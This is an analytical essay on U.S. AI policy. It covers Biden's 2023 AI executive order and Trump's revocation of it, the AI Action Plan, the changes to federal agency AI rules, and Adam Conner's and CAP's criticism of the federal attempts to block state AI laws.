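# Adam Conner and the Center for American Progress on Trump's AI Orders and AI Action Plan

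## Biden's AI order, its revocation and what replaced it

Adam Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive think tank in Washington, and a critic of the AI policy that President Donald Trump has pursued since January 2025. According to his CAP biography, he founded Facebook's Washington office in 2007 and spent seven years on the company's privacy and public policy team, where he ran political outreach and election work. He was then a vice president at Brigade, a civic engagement platform, and the first Washington employee of Slack, the workplace messaging company. He is the first person to lead CAP's technology policy team.

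Most of the documents Conner has criticized are executive orders or plans that resulted from them. Much of the later argument depends on what a president can do with an executive order.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order has legal force only if the president draws on a power in the Constitution or one that Congress has delegated. In domestic matters the power usually comes from Congress, as with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defense-related contracts ahead of others and allocate materials. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic.

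An executive order is invalid unless a statute or the Constitution authorizes it. President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court struck the order down because it had neither source of authority. An executive order also cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), and a president cannot freely attach new conditions to federal grants. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered Trump's first-term order withholding grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court reasoned that the power to spend belongs to Congress, which had not delegated the authority to impose that condition.

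An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it immediately, without consulting anyone, unless Congress has written its terms into a statute. Presidents have revoked and reinstated some orders over decades. In 1992 the first President Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the rule in 1993, the second President Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

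### Conner's 2023 report

Conner asked Biden for an executive order on AI in April 2023, six months before Biden signed one. ChatGPT was still new, and a widely signed open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Conner (2023) thought a pause was unlikely, given the commercial incentives, and would not help without a plan to go with it. "We cannot allow the Age of AI to be another age of self-regulation," he said in the Center for American Progress press release *CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*.

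The plan he had in mind was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published in October 2022. The nonbinding document sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. By 2023, when CAP was asking President Joe Biden to give the blueprint force, Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on it as the office's acting director, was a distinguished senior fellow at the think tank.

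Conner's central request was that the government start with its own use of AI. In Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order*, he said one of the real powers of a new order was the government's ability to live by its values in that use. For that he relied on the Blueprint and on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. He also wanted Biden to build on two AI orders Trump had signed in his first term.

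Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023. Set against Conner's main recommendations, it looks like this:

| Conner's recommendation | Biden's order |
|---|---|
| A White House Council on AI, co-chaired by the domestic policy, economic and science offices | Created, with the deputy chief of staff for policy as chair |
| Every agency to apply the Blueprint to its own use of AI | In part: minimum practices, derived from the Blueprint and the NIST framework, for uses that affect people's rights or safety |
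| An assessment under the NIST framework of every AI tool that agencies or contractors deploy, with public summaries | In part: the same minimum practices, with recommendations on extending them to AI that agencies buy |
| Agencies to publish a list of their existing powers over AI and their plans for using them | No published list, but instructions or encouragement to use existing powers |
| An analysis of AI in every new federal regulation | Absent |
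| A national plan for job losses | Two reports on the labor market and displaced workers, and principles for employers |
| The White House Competition Council to examine the AI market | A general instruction to agencies to promote competition |
| The National Security Council and the science office to set out options against systems that threaten public safety | Studies of weapons risks, and compulsory reports from developers of the largest models |
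| The Commerce Department to study ways of tracking chips and computing clusters | Compulsory reports on large clusters, but no tracking or licensing of chips |

On the day of the signing, the Center for American Progress said that the order included many of the principles it had been calling for since April. That is fair, but the overlap doesn't show that the report influenced the drafters, who already had the government's own Blueprint and NIST framework. Biden went further than Conner had asked on the most dangerous systems, using a power he already had to require companies to report. Conner had wanted officials to work out what a president could legally do about, for example, "runaway artificial general intelligence", and he pointed to the trouble two administrations had had acting against TikTok.

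Conner did not expect an executive order to be enough. He wrote that Congress had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years and would probably regulate AI only once, if at all. In CAP's statement on the signing, Nelson said that some important guardrails, including privacy protections, could come only from Congress.

### What Biden's order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) consists almost entirely of tasks for federal agencies, with deadlines from 30 days to a year and a half. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, had to require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and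 it had to set minimum practices for risky uses of AI. These included checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency uses AI, and giving them a human review of an adverse decision.

Other tasks concerned the wider economy. The Labor Department was to publish guidance for federal contractors on AI and discrimination in hiring, and the housing department was to publish guidance on tenant screening. The order also instructed agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists and start a pilot program giving researchers access to computing power and data. Biden only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to act, because the order's definition of an agency excludes them. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, therefore classes the order as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector.

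The duties on companies take up a few pages of section 4.2. The first set concerned what the order calls dual-use foundation models: broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Under the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department was to require their developers to report three things to the government on an ongoing basis:

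- their current and planned training work, and how they protect it against intruders;
- who owns and holds the model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output, and how the company secures them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done to meet its safety objectives.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

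The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach the other threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the maximum.

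The third set dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden ordered Commerce to propose regulations, so these duties would begin only once a rule was in force. Cloud companies would have to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Provisionally, a model would count if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and record at least their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they connected from.

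Biden's order required a developer above the threshold to tell the government about a model and its test results, but the developer could release the model without a license or government approval.

### The revocation and the replacement order

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancels it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The opening statement of reasons attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Trump also revoked Biden's 2023 order on racial equity, which the AI order had cited as a basis for its civil-rights work. He told two of his policy councils to review all agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

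That review mattered because the agencies had largely finished the work Biden's order assigned them. By the end of 2024, the Biden administration reported that they had met their goals, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). OMB had issued a memorandum on how agencies use AI in March 2024 and another on how they buy it in October 2024. Revoking the order removed the instruction behind these documents but did not automatically cancel them, and two days after the revocation Wiley called the fate of many such efforts uncertain. Two other Biden orders from January 2025, one on sites for AI data centers and one on cybersecurity, were still in force at that point.

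The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) followed on January 23 as the replacement. It fills barely two pages and sets a single policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to produce an action plan. The same three officials were to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that obstructed the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant any exemptions they could until those changes were complete. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda. The order contains no thresholds and no duties for companies.

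### The AI Action Plan

On February 6 the White House science office asked the public what the plan should contain. According to *Comments Received*, a page by NITRD, the federal office that ran the process, the request sought the priority actions needed to sustain American dominance in AI. Universities, industry groups, companies and state, local and tribal governments were invited to reply (White House, 2025). The comment period closed on March 15. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported an early count of 8,755 responses. Among those that commenters had released themselves, it noted interest in the use of copyrighted works to train models and in federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state AI laws. In April the White House published the comments, which by then numbered more than 10,000 (White House, 2025).

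The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It was written by Michael Kratsios, the director of the science office; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan presents AI as a race for global dominance and groups its proposals under three pillars. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan.

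The first pillar, on innovation, is the longest, with 15 subsections in an outline of the plan by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They include a search for federal regulations to revise or repeal, a proposal that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award money, support for models whose weights anyone can download, and training for workers. One proposal would remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the NIST risk framework, which Conner had wanted agencies to use as their standard. CSET points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

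The second pillar, on infrastructure, calls for faster permits for data centers and chip factories, federal land to build them on, and a larger power grid. It favors geothermal and nuclear energy and leaves out solar and wind. Under the third pillar, on foreign policy, the government would help American firms sell allies complete packages of hardware, models and software, while tightening controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment.

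The third pillar also retains some concerns of Biden's order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, would work with developers to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Institutions that receive federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, a condition Biden had also sought to place on such funding. The plan does not address immigration, although Biden had given the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security pages of instructions on it and many of the public comments had urged action.

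The plan is a set of non-binding recommendations. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the three executive orders Trump signed alongside it do bind federal agencies, within the limits of presidential power. One order speeds up federal permits for data centers. Another gives the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for exporting American AI. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", restricts which language models agencies may buy.

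## The criticism of the revocation and of the lost civil-rights protections

Alondra Nelson, rather than Conner, responded for CAP in a statement on the day Trump signed the revocation. She accused Trump of "creating chaos" for the people who develop and deploy AI. She wrote that he had repealed the order for political reasons, and called the repeal "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires". She said that repealing it with "no thoughtful replacement" would leave Americans unprotected from the risks of AI and therefore unable to enjoy its benefits.

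The White House explained the revocation three days later in a fact sheet on the replacement order. Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) reports that the White House called Biden's order dangerous and said its "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership.

Conner took up the question of burden in August 2026, in an article mainly about the federal reviews of new models that began that year. Biden's order, he wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), had only "two principal categories of regulations on AI and cloud companies", both small next to what Trump had since assembled. (The order has three sets of company duties if reports on computing clusters count separately from reports on models. Conner presumably counts them together.)

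### What companies gained and the public lost

Conner's description fits the text of the order better than the fact sheet's does. A developer above the threshold had to report to the government but could still release its model, and the duties for cloud companies still depended on a further regulation. The White House would have a stronger case if it focused on where the order was heading. The order had directed agencies to work on guidance about hiring, tenant screening and much else, and a cautious company may treat guidance as a rule. But that worry is about what officials might have done later, and it doesn't make the existing duties heavy.

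But if the duties on companies were light, the public can't have lost much protection when they ended. The government did lose information when it stopped receiving red-team results for the largest models, but officials could not have blocked a release because of those results. Nelson's warning about an unprotected public and Conner's remark about two small categories are both right only if most of the protection lay outside the company duties. I think most of it lay in the rules for the government's own use of AI.

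Some of Nelson's other charges hold up better than others. There was no replacement on January 20, and the January 23 order set up a process for writing one but included no safeguards. On the charge of chaos, Eric Gastfriend, executive director of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new order a placeholder and said that agencies had already frozen work on AI policies begun under Biden, according to Route Fifty. That is evidence of disruption inside the government, but Nelson was talking about developers, and the few above the reporting threshold just had less to report. Nelson offered no evidence in her statement for the charge of payback, and Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign.

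### The rules for the government's own AI

Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, had put the main civil-rights protections in a March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024) set minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. A system was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organization, and the decision significantly affected their civil rights, their opportunities in areas such as housing and jobs, or their access to important government services.

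Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply the practices or stop using the system, although OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. For both categories, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, and keep monitoring it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

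Agencies had further duties for rights-impacting systems, most of them about discrimination. They had to check whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. Young also told agencies to look for proxies, meaning data that can stand in for a protected characteristic such as race or age. Agencies had to notify people when AI produced a decision against them, and those people could ask for a human to reconsider it.

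Trump's January 23 order gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. Nik Marda, who had worked at the White House science office under Biden, told Route Fifty that this looked like an attempt to strip "all the civil rights protections" from the government's use of AI. He pointed out that Trump's own 2020 order on AI, and the bipartisan law that requires OMB to issue such guidance, both name civil rights as an objective.

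The outcome was milder than Marda feared. The new memo, M-25-21, appeared on April 3, 2025, ten days late. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced Young's two categories with one, "high-impact" AI, and told agencies to maintain strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, kept most of the general practices and dropped several of those specific to rights:

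| Practice | M-24-10, for rights-impacting AI | M-25-21, for high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before use | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Testing before use, and review by someone outside the development team | Required | Required |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required | Absent |
| Acting on discrimination | Monitor for it, reduce it, and stop using the AI for decisions if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains | Describe planned measures against it, monitor for possible breaches of civil-rights law, and stop if proper mitigation is impossible |
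| Public involvement | Consult affected communities and ask for public feedback | Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required | Absent |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Where practicable, with exceptions | Absent, except where possible in pilot programs |

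Vought also gave agencies a year to document that they were following the practices. He rescinded Young's memo only four months after its deadline, so the public lost protections that had barely started, and the reduced set was not due until April 2026.

### One eligibility tool under both memos

A hypothetical example shows the practical effect of the missing rows. Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that scores applications and recommends which to reject. The tool wrongly rejects 4 percent of eligible applicants under 60 and 9 percent of those aged 60 or over. One in five eligible applicants is 60 or over, so the tool wrongly rejects 5 percent of eligible applicants overall.

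Both memos list decisions about benefits among the uses presumed to be risky. Under Young's memo, the agency would have had to compare results across groups and would have found the gap. It would then have had to narrow the gap if it amounted to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the tool for decisions if it could not deal with the risk of unlawful discrimination. Under Vought's memo, the agency must test the tool, document its potential effects on civil rights and watch for results that may break civil-rights law. A careful official would still break the results down by age, but a less careful one could stop after recording the 5 percent and noting that it beats the old process.

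Suppose the tool wrongly rejects a 67-year-old woman. Young's memo entitled her to a notice that AI had led to the rejection, with a contact and information about any right to appeal. Where practicable, she could also have asked for a human caseworker from the start. Vought's memo keeps the human review and the appeal but doesn't require the agency to tell her that AI was involved. She can still argue that she qualifies, but she is less likely to ask whether the tool makes more mistakes with people her age, and if nobody asks, the agency may never find out.

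An agency may also find it easier than before to keep the tool outside the rules. Young presumed that a system affected rights if it controlled or "significantly influenced" a listed decision, and only the agency's chief AI officer could decide otherwise, after a documented risk assessment. Vought's presumption covers only AI that is a principal basis for the decision, and another official can document an exception and notify the chief AI officer. An agency could argue that its caseworkers decide and that the score is only one factor they consider. It could also run the tool as a pilot of limited scale and duration, which is exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it.

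Agencies must obey civil-rights statutes under either memo. The memos differ in how hard an agency has to look for violations, and that search matters a good deal when the person harmed by a decision can't see how it was made.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) is more reassuring, finding the continuity between the two administrations more striking than the change. Vought did keep the chief AI officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024, the public inventories of AI systems, and the rule that agencies must shut down noncompliant systems. Brookings does note that the new list of presumed high-impact uses omits election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. The list also omits systems that detect emotions or recommend who should have custody of a child, although it isn't exhaustive and the general definition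 may still cover some of these uses.

I find this persuasive about the offices and procedures, but less so about the protections for individuals, because Brookings does not discuss the loss of the group comparison, the notice or the opt-out. The Federation of American Scientists worries instead that, because agencies now have to build more of their own safeguards, a well-funded department may protect people properly while a poorer one does not, and the poorer one may run the tools that matter most to low-income people.

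### The risk framework and "woke AI"

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 would extend the retreat from measuring disparities to NIST's risk framework. The plan describes its proposal to delete references to diversity, misinformation and climate change as a way to protect "free speech" and "American values", as quoted in Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation*.

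The framework is guidance, so deleting a passage would not by itself forbid anyone to test for bias, but Young's memo had encouraged agencies to draw on the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Order Against Woke AI Will Create Real Harm* argues that without diversity in the evaluation, tools for policing, health care and education may treat the results of past discrimination as neutral. It adds that pressure to leave out climate could weaken forecasts of wildfires, floods and crop yields. The argument about bias seems stronger to me, because a forecaster has reasons to include climate data whatever NIST writes, whereas an agency may well skip a comparison between groups if nobody asks for it.

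On the same day, Trump signed the order on "woke AI", which concerns what language models tell their users. Its opening section, reproduced in George Mason University's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, Executive Order 14319* (2025), argues that ideological biases and social agendas built into a model can make its output less accurate. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reports that the order bars agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, which the order defines by reference to diversity programs, critical race theory and "transgenderism". At the signing, Trump said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI ..."

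The order applies to federal purchasing and does not ban any model, but it can still influence companies because the government is the technology industry's biggest customer. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) concluded that companies would now have to weigh their content decisions against the administration's whims.

Both sides in this dispute object to biased AI, but they mean different things by bias. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil-rights coalition, said that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for people. She was thinking of systems that treat some groups worse, while the order is about the opinions a chatbot expresses. A chatbot could satisfy the order while the benefits agency's tool went on rejecting eligible older people at twice the rate of eligible younger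 ones.

Conner has mentioned the order only briefly. In his August 2026 article, he cites it as one of several attempts by the administration to control speech. He writes that it is "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding unconstitutional changes to a model's content before allowing its release, but he does not report a case of this happening.

In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, an editorial in *Science*, Nelson (2026) accepts that Trump has rescinded Biden-era safety policies but considers it misleading to call his approach deregulatory. The abstract calls it "hyper-regulation", in which the executive shapes AI at its own discretion through means such as investment in private firms, immigration controls and research funding. The "woke AI" order supports her reading, because an administration that objected to reporting duties has attached a condition about viewpoints to federal contracts.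 The order also complicates her January 2025 statement, which presented the danger mainly as an absence of rules.

### The reception of the plan

Conner and CAP do not seem to have published an assessment of the Action Plan as a whole. Conner's comments are about particular policies, so the general criticism of the plan comes from other organizations.

Some of the criticism was very broad. In *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said that the plan pursued "deregulation at all costs while disadvantaging consumers". He objected to federal land for "dirty data centers" and to the review of past cases by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center accused the administration of promoting rapid adoption while ignoring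 well-documented harms to people and the environment. The plan also leaves out issues that have little to do with civil rights, such as the use of copyrighted works in training. A senior official told ABC News that this was a matter for the courts, Good Morning America reports.

The plan's defenders saw it as a correction. Brent Gardner of the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argued in *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* that Biden had spent four years trying to control AI centrally, and that the plan put Americans' ingenuity ahead of bureaucrats. Neil Bradley of the Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, stressed faster permits and reliable, affordable energy in *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025). CSET noted that the plan adopted many recommendations from the public comments, which is some evidence that the White House considered outside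 views.

These are substantial arguments for the parts of the plan about power lines and data centers, but they don't really answer the objection about discrimination, since the government could speed up permits and still tell applicants when AI has rejected them. Some supporters also had reservations. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* welcomed the support for open-source models, better datasets and technical standards, but said success would also depend on whether Congress created a national framework aimed at specific harms.

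A year later there was a record to examine. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit broadly sympathetic to the plan, sorted its 103 recommendations by their status on August 27, 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The administration had completed or partly implemented 61 recommendations, or 59 percent, but had fully delivered on only 7. "Completed" means only that an agency has produced something such as guidance or a purchasing program. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its AI export program but had not publicly named a priority package. Agencies had selected sites for data centers, but the plan had not produced a completed data center or new power supply. The Wilson Center blames this on how hard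 it has become to build anything in America. A year is also a short time for a power project.

Other parts had progressed further. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published evaluations of several Chinese models, although the Wilson Center could not determine how agencies used the findings. A federal program for sharing computing resources had supported more than 600 research teams. The General Services Administration had negotiated access to commercial AI for agencies, but congressional auditors found that it and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

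The audit helps rebut the claim that the plan was only rhetoric. It can't settle the dispute with the consumer and civil-rights groups, because it measures whether agencies carried out the recommendations, and the groups objected largely to what the recommendations left out.

### Whether restoring Biden's order would be enough

A future president could reinstate Biden's order word for word, but this would recover less than one might expect. Developers would again have to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order's provisional threshold. That threshold measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. If developers found ways to train better models with fewer operations, one of the most capable models of its time could fall below the threshold, and its developer would not have to report it.

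The idea could still work, because Biden had allowed the Commerce Department to write its own technical definition. Officials could lower the number or base the duty on what a model can do. Reports on large computing clusters would also still be required, since that rule depends on the hardware, not on any one model. But officials would have to revise the definition, and a lower number could go out of date in the same way.

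Reviving Biden's order would not by itself bring back the civil-rights protections either. Vought rescinded Young's memo separately, so a new budget director would have to issue those rules again. The director could do so without reviving the order, since Vought himself cites the AI in Government Act of 2020 as requiring OMB's guidance. A new memo could restore the group comparisons, notices and opt-outs, but another administration could remove them just as easily unless Congress wrote them into law.

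## The attempts to block state AI laws, and the charge of industry influence

State laws stay in force when a new president takes office, so they can offer more lasting protection than a budget director's memo. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and by 2025 a few states had begun to write their own. That year the administration and its allies in Congress tried to block these state laws through two bills, a recommendation in the AI Action Plan and finally an executive order.

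### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of its tax and budget bill. The Senate was using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule bars such a bill from including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy purpose. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, wrote the moratorium into the statute for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for state broadband projects, and added $500 million in new money.

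In *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (2025), Nicole Alvarez, a senior policy analyst on Conner's team, argued that the June 5 draft would bind every state, although the committee presented the moratorium as a condition for receiving funds. She pointed out that two clauses let the Commerce Department withhold or take back BEAD money from a state that broke the moratorium, but that the clause imposing the moratorium did not mention money. A state that refused the money would still have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. In the press release on her analysis, Conner commented on the new money, comparing spending broadband funds on AI to spending a road-building budget on cars.

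On June 25 the committee issued a new version, called a "temporary pause". It applied to states that received a commitment of BEAD money after the bill became law. Cruz said that only states seeking a share of the new $500 million would have to accept the pause. Conner and Alvarez replied in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that the wording could apply to the whole BEAD fund, about 85 times that amount.

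A state that turned down the new money and went on enforcing its AI law would still have to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause. If the Commerce agency that runs BEAD rejected the certification, the state could not spend its original grant. The agency could also cancel the grant and offer it again with the pause as a condition. Conner and Alvarez thought it more likely that the agency would just delay. No state had yet received its full award, and the agency could hold up a state's final plan until the state gave in. They also cited a tweet in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a small voluntary program could hardly do.

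They had found a real ambiguity. CAP says the next draft, dated June 27, addressed nearly every point they had raised. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, describes the final drafts as endangering only the BEAD money of states that accepted part of the $500 million. CAP did not necessarily cause the change, because the Senate parliamentarian had also advised Cruz to rewrite the text. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the pause.

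### The Action Plan and the defense bill

Three weeks later the AI Action Plan advised agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding funds, which similarly tied money to state rules but did not need a vote. The plan also raised the possibility that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could preempt state AI laws under the Communications Act. Bullock considers this theory weak because, under existing precedents, AI systems are not among the services the act covers. He quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

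In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Some Republicans objected. On December 2, House majority leader Steve Scalise said supporters were "looking at other places" for the measure (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

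### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. It lets federal officials act against state AI laws through lawsuits and funding restrictions. The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy, and the Commerce Department must identify the "onerous" ones. States with such laws become ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. The order also covers discretionary grants from every federal agency. Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion for the non-deployment funds and puts discretionary grants to state and local governments at more than roughly $250 billion a year.

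Conner responded for CAP the same month in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* (2025). He argued first that a president has no power to preempt state law, because only Congress can.

Bullock was writing about a leaked draft of the order, which Conner calls similar but not identical to the final text. Bullock agrees with Conner that a president generally cannot preempt state laws by decree, but adds that the draft did not purport to. Conner opens by saying that the final order seeks to "unlawfully nullify" state laws, but he concedes that it "does not technically assert a blanket negation" of them. Conner's rule also needs qualifying, because an agency's regulation can displace state law if Congress has given the agency that power. Bullock doubted, however, that existing regulations would reach many of the laws the administration was after.

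So the order's effect depends on whether its lawsuits and funding restrictions hold up in court. Conner expected the lawsuits to rest mainly on an argument that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had made in September 2025. The argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce between the states. Under it, a state may not unduly obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not acted. The firm argued that some state AI laws impose heavy burdens across the country and are unlikely to make residents of the states that passed them much safer.

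Bullock calls the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws named in the draft. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors in-state businesses. Supporters of the argument prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law can fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But *Pike* concerned an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state also had to be packed there. The rule's only purpose was to help the growers, and the Court expressly distinguished it from safety legislation. A court that struck down an AI safety law on this basis would have to overrule the legislature's judgment that the law makes people safer. Bullock allows that the task force might defeat some other state law, such as one that exempted local developers.

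Bullock is much less sure about the broadband grants. In November 2025, a federal district court ruled against the Transportation Department for requiring states to help enforce immigration law in return for grants. It found that the condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. States could make the same arguments about broadband grants, and Bullock finds each at least somewhat plausible, but he declines to predict the result. Conner calls the whole order "legally unjustifiable", which is more confident about the grants than the legal analysis supports.

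His second argument is that the order works mainly by threat. A state could sue and win, but the case would take months or years, and a legislature would have to weigh that delay before passing a law. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, from the law firm Baker Botts, supports this argument. Before the task force can stop a law, Commerce must refer the law, the Justice Department must sue and a court must grant an injunction, which is hard to obtain. Bullock, too, thinks the prospect of losing broadband money for years could deter some states, whatever a court eventually decided.

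The pressure would fall unevenly. Bullock quotes two commentators who noted that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it. In December 2025, 24 states and territories were still waiting for approval of their final BEAD plans, and Conner warned them that the commerce secretary, who would draw up the list of onerous laws, also oversees the program. The White House has also put more direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

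Conner's third argument concerns a promise by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who had tweeted that preemption would spare child safety laws and local decisions about data centers. That exemption appears in section 8 of the order, which tells officials to draft a proposal for Congress that leaves those subjects out. It doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Conner has the better reading of the text. Sacks could answer that he was talking about preemption, and that only the proposal to Congress would preempt anything, but a governor who read his tweet would reasonably have expected more protection.

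### The case against a patchwork

The administration's main justification is that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's memo creating the task force, quotes the order's claim that a patchwork makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". A small company that sells a hiring tool in ten states could face ten sets of tests and disclosures, with fewer lawyers than Google has to handle them.

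The best-known estimate is of the federal government's savings, not start-ups' compliance costs. According to S&P Global (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035.

Conner replies that few AI laws are in force compared with the thousands of bills that industry groups mention. That was a fair answer in 2025, but it gets weaker as states pass more laws, which he wants them to do. The patchwork argument is also stronger for some companies than others. Conflicting state rules about how to build a model would be a serious problem for a developer that releases one model to the whole country, but an insurer that uses AI to assess claims already has to follow different insurance rules in each state.

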